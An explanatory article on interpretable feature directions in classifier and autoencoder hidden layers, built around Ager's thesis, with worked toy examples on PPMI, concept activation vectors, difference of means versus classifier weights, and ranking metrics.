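# Semantic feature directions in the hidden layers of classifiers and autoencoders

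## Hidden layers as spaces of features

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, represents the input as a list of numbers. These numbers can serve as coordinates, so each input becomes a point in a space. Some directions in that space, called semantic feature directions, order the inputs by a property that people can name, such as how frightening a film is or how rural a place is. Researchers look for these directions to get a readable description of each input, which a simple classifier can then use, and to find out what a network has learned from its training data.

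In *Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, Ager (2021) applied the same procedure for finding directions to text classifiers, which sort documents into classes, and text autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. The idea also applies beyond text. *Interpretability and the nature of latent representations in deep neural networks* (2025) describes concept-based interpretability as dealing with textures, shapes and parts of objects that appear as directions in a model's hidden layers.

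### One film in a small classifier

Suppose a classifier has to tell from reviews whether a film is a horror film. Its three inputs measure how strongly the reviews associate the film with the words "blood", "ghost" and "wedding". The hidden layer has two nodes. Each node multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

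Suppose the first node has the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the second has −0.2, 0 and 1. A slasher film with the inputs 2, 1 and 0 gives the first node a sum of 1.5 and the second a sum of −0.4. Applying tanh to these sums gives the hidden-layer values 0.905 and −0.380. The output node multiplies these values by its weights, 3 and −1, and adds the results to get about 3.1. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts this sum into a 0.96 probability of horror.

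The pair (0.905, −0.380) is the film's position in the hidden layer. Two more invented films get their positions in the same way:

| Film | Inputs (blood, ghost, wedding) | Position in the hidden layer | Score on the direction (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slasher | 2, 1, 0 | (0.905, −0.380) | 0.95 |
| Ghost romance | 0, 2, 1 | (0.462, 0.762) | −0.09 |
| Wedding comedy | 0, 0, 2 | (−0.762, 0.964) | −1.19 |

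The last column gives each film's dot product with a direction, which is an arrow in the space, here running from the origin to (0.8, −0.6). The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which for the slasher gives 0.8 × 0.905 + (−0.6) × (−0.380), or 0.95. Sorting the films by this score puts the slasher first and the wedding comedy last. If people would put the films in the same order when asked how frightening they are, the arrow is a plausible direction for "scary". Doubling the arrow's length would double every score without changing the order, so only its direction matters.

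A straight line at right angles to the arrow, through all the points that score −0.5, has the slasher and the ghost romance on one side and the comedy on the other. If reviewers used the word "scary" for the first two films and never for the third, this line separates the films with that label from the film without it. In three dimensions the boundary is a flat plane, and in a hundred dimensions it is the flat equivalent, called a hyperplane. Separability means how well such a boundary divides the objects that have a label from those that lack it. This example started with the arrow, but in practice an algorithm first finds the boundary from the labels, and the arrow perpendicular to it becomes the direction.

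That step derives a graded ranking from yes-or-no labels. Ager expects documents far from the boundary on the positive side to be the most representative of the word, and documents near the boundary to be ambiguous. This assumption is reasonable, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to check it by looking at the rankings.

### From word counts to an embedding

A real text network needs a numerical input for thousands of words. The usual starting point is a bag of words, a table that has a row for each document and a column for each word and ignores word order. Raw counts favour long documents and common words, so Ager weights them by positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

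ppmi(d, w) = max(0, log [ P(w, d) / (P(w) · P(d)) ])

Here P(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, divided by the number of words in the whole collection. P(w) is the word's share of the collection and P(d) is the document's share. The fraction therefore compares how often the word occurs in the document with how often it would occur there by chance.

Suppose a collection contains a million words, 10,000 of them from one film's reviews. If "scary" occurs 500 times in the collection, we would expect it to occur five times in those reviews by chance. If it occurs 50 times, the ratio of actual to expected occurrences is 10, and the weight is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If "good" occurs 8,000 times in the collection and 80 times in the film's reviews, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0, because the word is no more common in these reviews than in the whole collection.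 Words that occur less often than expected would have negative weights, which the formula sets to 0.

In a PPMI vector, a word that fits a film well can still get a weight of 0 because no reviewer used it. Derrac and Schockaert (2015) pointed out this drawback in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*. They therefore compressed the vectors into an embedding, a space with far fewer dimensions in which similar documents lie close together. Ager did the same with 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. He compared four methods of producing unsupervised embeddings, which are made without class labels.

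Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts with a table of how much each pair of documents differs. Derrac and Schockaert, and later Ager, measure this difference by the angle between the documents' PPMI vectors, rescaled so that 0 means the same mix of words and 1 means no weighted word in common. MDS then places the documents as points whose straight-line distances match the table as closely as possible. The table grows with the square of the number of documents, so it has about 195 million entries for Ager's 13,978 films.

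Principal component analysis (PCA) builds each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the word columns. The first coordinate captures as much of the variation between documents as one such sum can. Each later coordinate captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Doc2Vec trains a small neural network on running text and learns a vector for each document and each word from which words appear near each other. It needs the original text, so Ager could not use it for his films and places, for which he had only word counts.

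The remaining method averages pre-trained word vectors. Ager used GloVe vectors, trained on Wikipedia and the Gigaword corpus, and averaged them over the words that occur at least twice in a document. He also tried weighting the average by frequency or PPMI and found, somewhat to his surprise, that the unweighted average did better.

Each column of a bag of words has a name, but Derrac and Schockaert note that the axes of an MDS embedding tend to have no intuitive meaning. A film's coordinate on axis 37, for example, may not correspond to any recognisable property of the film.

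The wish for meaningful axes comes from cognitive science. In *Conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors proposed a geometric theory of concepts to bridge the views of thought as symbol manipulation and as association in networks. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, by Gärdenfors and Williams, describes the geometry. Quality dimensions, such as pitch for sounds, correspond to the ways in which people judge things to be alike or different. An object is a point and a concept is a region. A natural property fills a convex region, so anything lying between two members is also a member. MDS was already a standard way to build such a space from people's similarity judgements. Derrac and Schockaert built their spaces for films, types of place and wines from text, then searched for named directions to use in place of the quality dimensions that MDS had not produced. They wanted these directions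 for commonsense reasoning, such as using "whiskey is stronger than beer" to guess the legal age for buying whiskey. Ager adopted their procedure, tested variants of it, and extended it from embeddings to hidden layers.

### Classifiers and autoencoders

A real network gets its weights from training. In a feed-forward network, where information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, a training algorithm compares the output with the correct answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over many repetitions, the positions of documents in the hidden layer shift too, and documents of the same class may end up close together. Because class labels influence these positions, a classifier's hidden layer should differ from an unsupervised embedding.

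Ager trained two classifiers. The word-input network takes a document's PPMI weights and has hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 nodes; he used the 100 activations of the second layer as coordinates. The embedding-input network takes an unsupervised embedding and has a single hidden layer with as many nodes as the embedding has dimensions, which makes the spaces before and after training easy to compare. Both networks have an output node for each class and predict all the classes at once. Ager reasoned that a network trained to recognise many genres must keep more of its input than one that only separates good reviews from bad ones, which could discard most of it.

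Earlier work had recommended hidden nodes that replace every negative sum with 0. Ager used tanh instead, because setting negative sums to 0 gave poor directions and no remarkable gain in performance, while the directions under tanh looked meaningful in early tests. He therefore chose his networks partly because their directions were readable, so his results are weaker evidence of how common such directions are in networks not chosen for that reason.

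In an autoencoder, an encoder maps the input to a hidden layer, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that layer rather than predict classes. A plain autoencoder usually has a hidden layer smaller than its input, so it has to compress the input and cannot simply copy it. A denoising autoencoder receives an input corrupted by random noise and has to restore the clean version. It can do that only by relying on regularities, for example that a film with high values on several horror-related coordinates probably had a high value on the one that the noise wiped out. Ager stacked autoencoders by feeding the hidden layer of each one to the next as input, starting with the MDS embedding of the films. He treated the activations of each hidden layer as a new space.

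### The three text collections

Ager worked with five collections in all. His experiments on classifiers use these three:

| Collection | Documents | What a document contains | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 13,978 | All the collected reviews of one film | 23 genres; 100 common plot keywords; UK and US age ratings |
| Place types | 1,383 | All the tags that Flickr users gave to photos carrying one place tag | 9 Foursquare categories; 7 GeoNames categories; 17 OpenCYC categories |
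| 20 Newsgroups | 18,302 | Posts from an online discussion group | The 20 groups |

The film and place-type data come from Derrac and Schockaert. They started with the 50,000 films that had the most votes on the Internet Movie Database, gathered reviews from four sources and kept the 15,000 films with the most review text. Ager then removed duplicates. A film can have several genres, and both a British and an American age rating. Cardiff University has put the PPMI vectors, MDS coordinates and class labels for both collections online, along with the directions Derrac and Schockaert found.

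The place-type dataset is built from the tags on 22.8 million Flickr photos. Each place type, such as "restaurant", is treated as a document made up of the other tags on the same photos, perhaps "food" or "waiter". The labels come from three existing catalogues of places. Ager's account of one of them, OpenCYC, is inconsistent. He mentions 25 classes in one passage but lists 17, the number left after he dropped every class with fewer than 30 examples. Because the dataset has only 1,383 documents and few positive examples per class, he did not expect a neural network to reach high accuracy on it.

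In 20 Newsgroups, each document belongs to exactly one group, such as baseball, cryptography or motorcycles. Ager removed headers, footers and quoted text to keep a classifier from relying on incidental patterns, such as the Canadian e-mail addresses with which many people signed their posts about Microsoft Windows.

For every task he trained on two thirds of the labelled documents, setting aside a fifth of those for tuning, and tested on the remaining third.

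### F1 and depth-limited trees

Most classes are rare, which makes accuracy a poor guide. If 50 of 1,000 films are horror films, a classifier that never labels a film as horror is right 95% of the time. Another classifier labels 60 films as horror and is right about 30 of them. It makes 30 false alarms and misses 20 horror films, so it is also right 95% of the time, although it is clearly more useful.

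The F1 score differs between the two classifiers. Precision is the share of the marked films that are horror, which for the second classifier is 30 out of 60, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the horror films that the classifier found, here 30 out of 50, or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so the second classifier scores 0.55. The first found no horror films and scores 0.

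Ager evaluated his features by using them as inputs to decision trees. A decision tree tests whether a document's value on some feature exceeds a threshold, and the result determines either the next test or the class. A depth-limited tree may apply only one, two or three tests in succession. One of Ager's depth-three trees, which recognises sports films, first tests a feature labelled "coach, sports, team, sport, football". A later test uses a feature labelled "virus", which Ager attributes to overfitting, probably to a single film about a virus.

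The test is informative because the trees are limited in depth. A tree with only one split can identify a genre only if a single feature corresponds to that genre. The axes of an embedding should do badly here, since the information about a genre is spread over many of them. Single words have a different weakness, because a tree that splits on "automobile" misses every discussion of cars that never uses the word. But the test measures only how well features match the class labels. A direction that ranked films perfectly by how slow they are would not help to classify them by genre, unless slowness was correlated with a genre.

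### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Ager describes his features as a disentangled representation, and the word has another use in machine learning with which his is easy to confuse.

In the study of image models, disentanglement usually means learning coordinates that each match one independent cause of the data. Tark (2022), in *Disentanglement of features in variational autoencoders*, calls a learned feature disentangled if it represents only a single property of an object. For pictures of chairs, one coordinate might control the viewing angle and another the chair's size, so that changing the angle would leave the size the same. InfoGAN, a network that generates images, is trained to learn disentangled features. On handwritten digits, it learned to represent which digit appears separately from the style of writing.

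Ager's sense is weaker. The space already exists, and the task is to redescribe it in named terms. In *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert describe an object e by its dot products with the feature directions d₁ to dₖ, written (e · d₁, …, e · dₖ). The features need not be independent, and Derrac and Schockaert state that their directions are typically not perpendicular. In the toy network above, a direction for "gory" might point to (1, 0), about 37 degrees away from "scary", and it would rank the three films in the same order.

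In some settings, Ager kept the 1,000 or 2,000 best single-word directions from embeddings of at most 200 dimensions. A 200-dimensional space can contain at most 200 linearly independent directions, so most of the scores along these directions are weighted sums of the others. Ager considers a representation disentangled if its features are interpretable and predict the natural classes of the domain. Two overlapping features, such as gore and fright, can both meet that standard. But because they overlap, we cannot treat them as separate causes or assume that a film could move along one without moving along the other.

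## Fitting a direction to a word or concept

To find a direction for a word, Derrac and Schockaert's procedure combines the positions of the documents with a record of which documents contain the word. Ager applied it to embeddings and to hidden layers in the same way:

1. Run every document through the trained network and record its activations in one hidden layer. For an unsupervised embedding, use the document's coordinates.
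2. Choose a word. Label a document positive if the word occurs in it at least once, and negative if it doesn't.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the positive documents from the negative ones, giving more weight to the rarer group.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's hyperplane, pointing towards the positive side. This is the word's direction.
5. Compute the dot product of each document's position with this vector, and sort the documents by the result.

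The linear classifier is a separate model that takes the activations as its input, so training it doesn't change the network's weights. Each word has its own classifier. In his experiments on hidden layers, Ager considered the 10,000 most frequent words of each collection, which means up to 10,000 classifiers for each space.

The third step uses weighting because most words, like most classes, are rare, and an unweighted classifier could do well by putting every document on the negative side. Ager used a standard software setting that gives both groups the same total weight. If a word occurs in 200 of the 13,978 films, each film with the word counts about 69 times as much as each film without it.

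### Six films in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden layer has two nodes and a collection has six films, three of which have the word "scary" in their reviews. The simplest way to get a direction for "scary" is to subtract the average position of the films without the word from the average position of the films with it. The films with the word average (2, 1) and the films without it average (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 1).

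| Position of the film | Does "scary" occur? | Score on (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Yes | 12 |
| (2, 1) | Yes | 9 |
| (1, 2) | Yes | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | No | −3 |
| (−2, 0) | No | −8 |
| (−3, −1) | No | −13 |

The point halfway between the two averages, (0, 0.5), has a score of 0.5. A boundary through that point, at right angles to the direction, puts all six films on the correct side. The three scary films have the same label, so the ranking among them comes entirely from their positions.

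This is also how the procedure can work despite misleading labels. Ager gives the example of a reviewer who finds it scary how much money goes into advertising films. Suppose the reviewer wrote this about a seventh film, a gentle documentary at (−2, −1). The word "scary" gives the film a positive label, which changes the difference of means to (3, 0.5) and turns the direction by less than five degrees. On the new direction the documentary scores −6.5 and ranks sixth out of seven. Its position depends on all the words in its reviews, so one use of "scary" hardly affects it.

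Stray labels do more harm when they are common, as they may be in the film collection. Each film's document contains all its collected reviews, so a common word will probably appear at least once for any film with many reviews. For such a word, the label partly measures how much people wrote about the film. Very rare words have the opposite problem, because their few positive documents may share many properties besides the one the word names.

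### The layer and the activation function

Each hidden layer has its own coordinates, so a word has a different direction in each one, and in some layers it may have no useful direction. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), simple properties such as colours and edges usually appear in the early layers of image classifiers, and more abstract ones, such as whether a photograph of skin includes a sticking plaster, appear closer to the output.

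Ager used the last hidden layer of both his classifiers. He gave the word-input network two hidden layers because networks with two consistently did better than networks with one in his preliminary tests. Extra layers did not significantly improve the embedding-input network.

The output nodes compute class predictions from weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so this layer contains a direction for every class before anyone fits one. In the three-film network of the previous section, the output node had the weights 3 and −1, so (3, −1) is a direction for "horror". Words closely related to a class should therefore be easy to separate in this layer, but words unrelated to the classes have no such advantage, because keeping them separable doesn't reduce the training loss.

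For each collection, Ager gave the embedding-input network the unsupervised embedding whose single-word directions had worked best in depth-three trees, which for 20 Newsgroups was a 100-dimensional Doc2Vec embedding. He assumed that such an embedding contained features the network could usefully adjust, so the experiment does not show whether a network would produce good directions from a poor embedding.

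Ager chose tanh over the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which gave poor directions, he thought, because it cuts off negative sums. Suppose two films give a node the sums −0.4 and −3. Under tanh their activations are −0.38 and −0.995, so the node can help separate the films along a direction. Under ReLU both activations are 0. But tanh also loses information at the extremes, where sums of 3 and 5 both give activations of almost 1.

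Ager didn't test the sigmoid function, and his result doesn't rule out useful directions in ReLU networks in general. Much of the work on directions in image classifiers, including Pahde and colleagues' work, uses ReLU networks. Useful directions may have been harder to find in Ager's small text networks, or they may have needed a different fitting method.

### Labels from examples, opposites and descriptions

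Word occurrence provides thousands of labels without hand labelling, but it requires text and a word for the property. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) removed both requirements by letting a user define a concept with examples. To find a direction for "striped" in an image classifier, the user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, then runs both sets through the network. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer and takes the vector perpendicular to its boundary, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector. Ager's method also trains a linear classifier and takes the perpendicular vector.

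The examples need not come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of its classes. Some of the experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. With so few examples, a good fit is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept, because a hyperplane can almost always separate any two groups when a layer has more nodes than there are examples. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images produces a vector. They typically repeated the fit 500 times with different random photographs, and discarded concepts whose effect on the network's predictions was inconsistent. Ager's procedure has the same weakness because it gives every word a direction, whether or not the word describes anything, so he had to score the directions afterwards.

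Kim and colleagues checked what a vector had captured by using it to sort images that were not used to fit it. They sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO examples. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. Sorting can confirm that a direction matches its name and can also reveal a bias in the examples.

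They sorted by cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so depends only on the angle between them. Sorting by dot product can give a different ranking because it also favors films far from the origin. In the six-film example, the film at (3, 0) has the highest dot product with (4, 1), but the film at (2, 1) has a slightly higher cosine, 0.976 against 0.970.

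The choice of negative examples also affects the direction. If we contrast photographs of brown hair and photographs of black hair each with random photographs, the two resulting vectors will probably point in similar directions, because both sets differ from the random photographs by showing hair. To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish one concept from the other, or striped textures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. In Ager's procedure, the negative examples for "scary" are all the films without that word, so the direction can also reflect anything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as gore or night-time settings.

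Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, built a direction for size without a classifier, by subtracting the GloVe word vector for "small" from the one for "large". They could then rank animals by the dot product of each animal's word vector with this difference. To depend less on one pair of words, they took three words for each end of the scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine possible differences.

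The precaution was necessary because different pairs of opposites, used singly, would have given rather different directions. On average, the difference for one pair lay about 57 degrees from the average of the other eight for the same feature. It lay about 84 degrees, nearly a right angle, from the average difference for another feature, so the nine differences did have something in common.

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, point out that if a banana is the only example of a sweet food, the direction may capture yellowness as well as sweetness, or instead of it. They use a description of a typical case instead. A large language model converts the phrase "a very sweet food" into a vector, which serves as the direction for sweetness. The same model converts each food's name into a vector, and the dot product of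 this vector with the sweetness direction is the food's score.

With an unmodified model this hardly worked. Using the language model Llama3-8B, Kumar and colleagues put pairs of foods in the right order 53.5% of the time, averaged over six aspects of taste, when guessing would give about 50%. The vectors for the descriptions lay in a different part of the space from the vectors for the foods. They therefore fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it further, on 123 properties that another language model had generated. Each property came with seven things that have it and four properties that those things lack. For "long river", the seven included the Nile and the Amazon, and the wrong properties included "short river" and "small city". The training minimised this loss:

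loss = −log [ exp(f₀ · c / T) / (exp(f₀ · c / T) + … + exp(f₄ · c / T)) ]

Here c is the average vector of the seven rivers, f₀ is the vector for "long river", and f₁ to f₄ are the vectors for the wrong properties. T is a constant that controls how strongly differences between the dot products affect the loss. The loss falls when the rivers' average has a larger dot product with the right description than with the wrong ones. After this training, accuracy on taste rose to 72.4%.

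Further training on rankings of rocks, smells and music barely changed the average for taste. A model with both kinds of training put pairs of films in the right order 71.1% of the time on 38 properties, including "scary" and "quirky", but only 61.6% of the time on a similar set for books. Its sweetness scores for 590 foods had a correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings. It did well on the most and least sweet foods but worse on those in between. For example, it rated coffee with sugar as much sweeter than people did.

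These results make prototype descriptions a practical way to rank things by a property without labels. The results are weaker evidence about what the original model had learned, because fine-tuning changes both the direction and the positions of the foods. Ager and Kim and colleagues did not change the network, so the directions they found describe a space that already existed.

### Classifiers and the difference of means

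Ager tried logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and found that they gave similar results. Both are linear classifiers that compute w · x + b for a document at position x, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The boundary is where this sum is 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. Changing b shifts the boundary without turning it, so b doesn't affect the ranking of documents.

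Logistic regression and support vector machines differ in how they choose w. Logistic regression applies the sigmoid function to w · x + b to get the probability that the document is positive, and picks the weights that make the actual labels most probable. Every document has some influence, although those far from the boundary on the correct side have very little. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. Its loss for each document is max(0, 1 − t(w · x + b)), where t is 1 for positive documents and −1 for negative ones, so a document far enough from the boundary on the correct side has no influence.

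In the six-film example, the closest films from the two groups are at (1, 2) and (−1, 1). The widest margin runs between them, and the direction perpendicular to it is (2, 1), about 13 degrees from the difference of means, (4, 1). The scores change to 6, 5, 4, −1, −4 and −7, but the films stay in the same order.

The widest-margin direction depends on very few documents. If the film at (1, 2) moves to (1, 1), the direction turns by 27 degrees, from (2, 1) to (1, 0), while the difference of means turns by less than five degrees. Pahde and colleagues saw similar instability in simulations with two overlapping groups of points. Support vector machines found visibly different directions when the groups were randomly sampled again, but the difference of means kept pointing in the correct direction.

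In practice, both classifiers include a penalty on the length of w, called regularisation, whose strength the researcher chooses. When the two groups have equal total weight, as in Ager's procedure, a very strong penalty brings both classifiers close to the difference of means. When the penalty is very weak and a line can separate the groups, both approach the widest-margin direction. As expected from this, Ager found little difference between them. The strength of the penalty can affect the direction more than the type of classifier does.

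The difference of means has no such setting. Pahde and colleagues derive it by turning the classifier's problem around. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas they predict each activation from the label. The best-fitting vector is then

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where a stands for the activations and t for the label. The numerator measures how each activation varies together with the label, and the denominator measures how much the label itself varies. If the label has only two values, coded as 0 and 1, h is exactly the average position of the documents with the concept minus the average position of those without it.

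### Why a classifier's weights can miss the signal

So far, the difference of means and the classifier's weights have given similar directions. They can also give very different ones, however much data we have, because the difference of means is how the activations change, on average, when the feature is present, while the weights are a way to combine the activations to detect the feature.

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers had taken large classifier weights as signs that a brain region was involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) showed with a simple case why this can be wrong. One sensor measures the brain signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor measures only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second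 measurement from the first, with weights (1, −1). Both weights are equally large, although the second sensor measures none of the brain signal.

The same can happen in a hidden layer. Suppose the first node's activation is s + d and the second node's is d, where s is how frightening a film is and d is an unrelated property, such as the film's age.

| Film | s | d | Position (s + d, d) | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
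|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening, old | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Frightening, recent | 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Calm, old | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Calm, recent | 0 | −2 | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |

The frightening films have the average position (1, 0) and the calm ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0). This correctly describes how fright changes the activations, since a more frightening film of the same age differs only along the first axis. But it ranks the films poorly, giving the calm old film a score of 2 and the frightening recent film a score of −1. The classifier's direction, (1, −1), cancels out the effect of age and ranks all four films correctly.

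A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows that an uninformative measurement can even get the larger weight. Two groups have average positions of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. It is negative because when one coordinate is unusually high, the other tends to be low. For bell-shaped groups like these, the best linear classifier multiplies the difference of means, (3, 0), by the inverse of the matrix that holds these variances and covariances:

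(0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

This is the same direction as (1, 2). The second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, although on its own it has almost no correlation with the group, 0.04 against 0.83 for the first coordinate. The combined score has a correlation of 0.92, because the second coordinate helps to cancel the noise in the first. Multiplying the weights by the original matrix reverses the effect:

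(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0)

The result lies along (1, 0), the direction in which the groups differ. Haufe and colleagues propose a version of this conversion for any linear classifier, so a researcher can recover the signal direction from a classifier that has already been fitted.

The size of the error depends on the noise. Pahde and colleagues work this out for a feature that lies along (1, 0), with some noise that affects both coordinates together and some that affects each separately. If the shared noise runs along (sin τ, cos τ) with a variance of 1, and the separate noise has a variance of σ², the weights that keep the score least noisy are

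(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

When τ is 45 degrees, the shared noise affects both coordinates equally. With σ² at 0.25, the weights are then (1, −0.67), about 34 degrees away from the feature direction. As σ² approaches 0, the weights approach (1, −1), as in the heartbeat example. When τ is 0 or 90 degrees, the shared noise runs along one of the axes, so the second weight is 0 and the weights point along the feature direction.

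The fitted direction also depends on the units of each coordinate. If we multiply one coordinate by 1,000, a logistic regression without a penalty divides that coordinate's weight by 1,000. Every document keeps its score, but the direction turns away from that coordinate's axis, while the difference of means turns towards it. With the difference of means, a coordinate can therefore dominate the ranking just because its values are large, so logistic regression has the advantage for ranking. Ager's tanh layers limit this problem, since all their activations lie between −1 and 1.

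Pahde and colleagues tested both approaches on image classifiers, using images in which they controlled the concept. They added a printed timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also used artificial pictures of birds in which a single body part defined each class. They could produce the same picture with and without the concept, so they measured how adding it changed the activations and took this change as the true direction.

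The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three kinds of picture. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the activations brought its weights closer to the true direction, but not as close as the difference of means.

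The test somewhat favours the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. But it does show that the usual classifier weights can be a poor guide to how a concept changes the activations in a real network. This matters when adding or removing a concept by shifting the activations, or when measuring how strongly a network's output responds to the concept.

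The difference of means ignores a disturbance only if the disturbance has the same average in both groups, which is largely true of the controlled pictures. Suppose that in the film example, the average d is two units higher for the frightening films than for the calm ones. The difference of means becomes (3, 2), which mixes fright with age, while the weights (1, −1) still isolate fright. Features tend to occur together in real text, so we can't assume that the difference of means is the pure direction of a concept.

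Ager uses his directions to rank documents and to supply features to decision trees. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for tasks like these, where the aim is to detect whether a concept is present. Ager's use of a classifier is therefore reasonable, but it limits what we can infer from the directions, because a large weight on a node doesn't show that the node responds to the word.

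Angles between directions need the same caution, because Ager later groups words whose directions are similar. In the four-film example, fright and age are unrelated. Yet the classifier's directions for fright, (1, −1), and age, (0, 1), are 135 degrees apart, which would suggest that old films tend to be calm. The differences of means, (1, 0) and (1, 1) after scaling, are 45 degrees apart, which would suggest that old films tend to be frightening.

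## Choosing, grouping and correcting directions

Even a word like "however" gets a direction, so Ager had to discard most of the directions. In his experiments on hidden layers, he scored the 10,000 directions in each space and kept the best 1,000.

Ager adopts Derrac and Schockaert's assumption that a word probably describes an important property if a linear classifier can tell, from the documents' positions alone, which of them contain it. An important property should affect how similar two films are. MDS positions films by similarity, so frightening films should be in one part of the space, while films whose reviews contain "however" should be spread throughout it. Ager expects the same of other embeddings because they also place similar documents together.

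Keeping a fixed number of words, such as the top thousand, can include words whose classifiers performed poorly. Alshaikh and colleagues instead set a minimum score and kept at most 5,000 of the words that reached it.

### Accuracy, kappa and F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of documents for which the classifier correctly predicts whether the word occurs. It has the weakness seen earlier with the horror films. If a word occurs in 50 of 1,000 films, a classifier that never predicts the word has 95% accuracy, and so does one that predicts it for 60 films and is right about 30 of them.

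Derrac and Schockaert used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the accuracy exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the classifier's accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy we would expect if it picked the same number of films at random. The second classifier picks 6% of the films, and 5% contain the word. On average, random picks would correctly predict the word for 0.06 × 0.05 of the films and its absence for 0.94 × 0.95, so pₑ is 0.896. The classifier's kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.52. The classifier that never predicts the word has an expected accuracy of 0.95, the same as its actual accuracy, so its kappa is 0.

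F1 also separates these two classifiers, but it is too high for common words. If a word occurs in 900 of 1,000 films, a classifier that predicts it for every film has an F1 of 0.95. Its kappa is 0, because it does not distinguish films that have the word from films that lack it.

### Scoring the whole ranking

Accuracy, kappa and F1 depend only on which side of the boundary each document falls. A direction can separate the two groups well and still rank the documents badly within each group. Ager therefore added normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from information retrieval that counts the top of a ranking most. He used it to compare a direction's ranking with the word's PPMI weights:

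DCG = g₁ / log₂ 2 + g₂ / log₂ 3 + g₃ / log₂ 4 + …

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal ranking)

The gain gᵢ is the word's PPMI weight in the document in place i. The ideal ranking sorts the documents by that weight, so a perfect direction scores 1. Suppose "scary" has the weights 3, 2, 1 and 0 in four films, and its direction puts the first two in the wrong order:

| Place | Divisor | Weight in the direction's ranking | Weight ÷ divisor | Weight in the ideal ranking | Weight ÷ divisor |
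|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3 | 1.89 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 4.39 | | 4.76 |

The NDCG is 4.39 / 4.76, or 0.92. Swapping the last two films instead would give 0.99. Ager also tried Spearman's rank correlation, but it counts mistakes at the bottom as heavily as mistakes at the top, and PPMI gives many of the lower-ranked documents the same weight.

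The formula in Ager's thesis departs from the standard one by using the weight itself as the gain in the numerator but 2 to the power of the weight, minus 1, in the denominator. Both gains are in common use, but the numerator and denominator should use the same one. With the exponential gain in both places, the ranking above would score 0.84. With the printed mixture, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.51. The error would also vary between words, because the exponential gain is larger than the weight when the weight is above 1 and smaller when it is between 0 and 1. Words with large weights, which tend to be rare, would score too low. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but if Ager's program used the printed formula, the error affected which words he kept.

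Even with the correct formula, a direction scores lower for ranking a frightening film near the top if no reviewer called the film "scary", although filling such gaps was one reason for using an embedding. Accuracy, kappa and F1 also count the film as an error if it falls on the positive side.

### Which words the scores select

Ager compared the four scores on a 200-dimensional MDS embedding of the films. All four put many obvious properties near the top, such as "horror", "thriller" and "laughs". The words that only NDCG put near the top included "satire", "melodrama" and "depressing". Kappa added words of praise and blame, such as "flawless" and "garbage", and words about the reviews, such as "critic" and "reviewed". F1 added common words like "company", "street" and "road", and accuracy added rarer ones like "woefully" and "spades". We would expect these last two results from the way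 the scores treat common and rare words.

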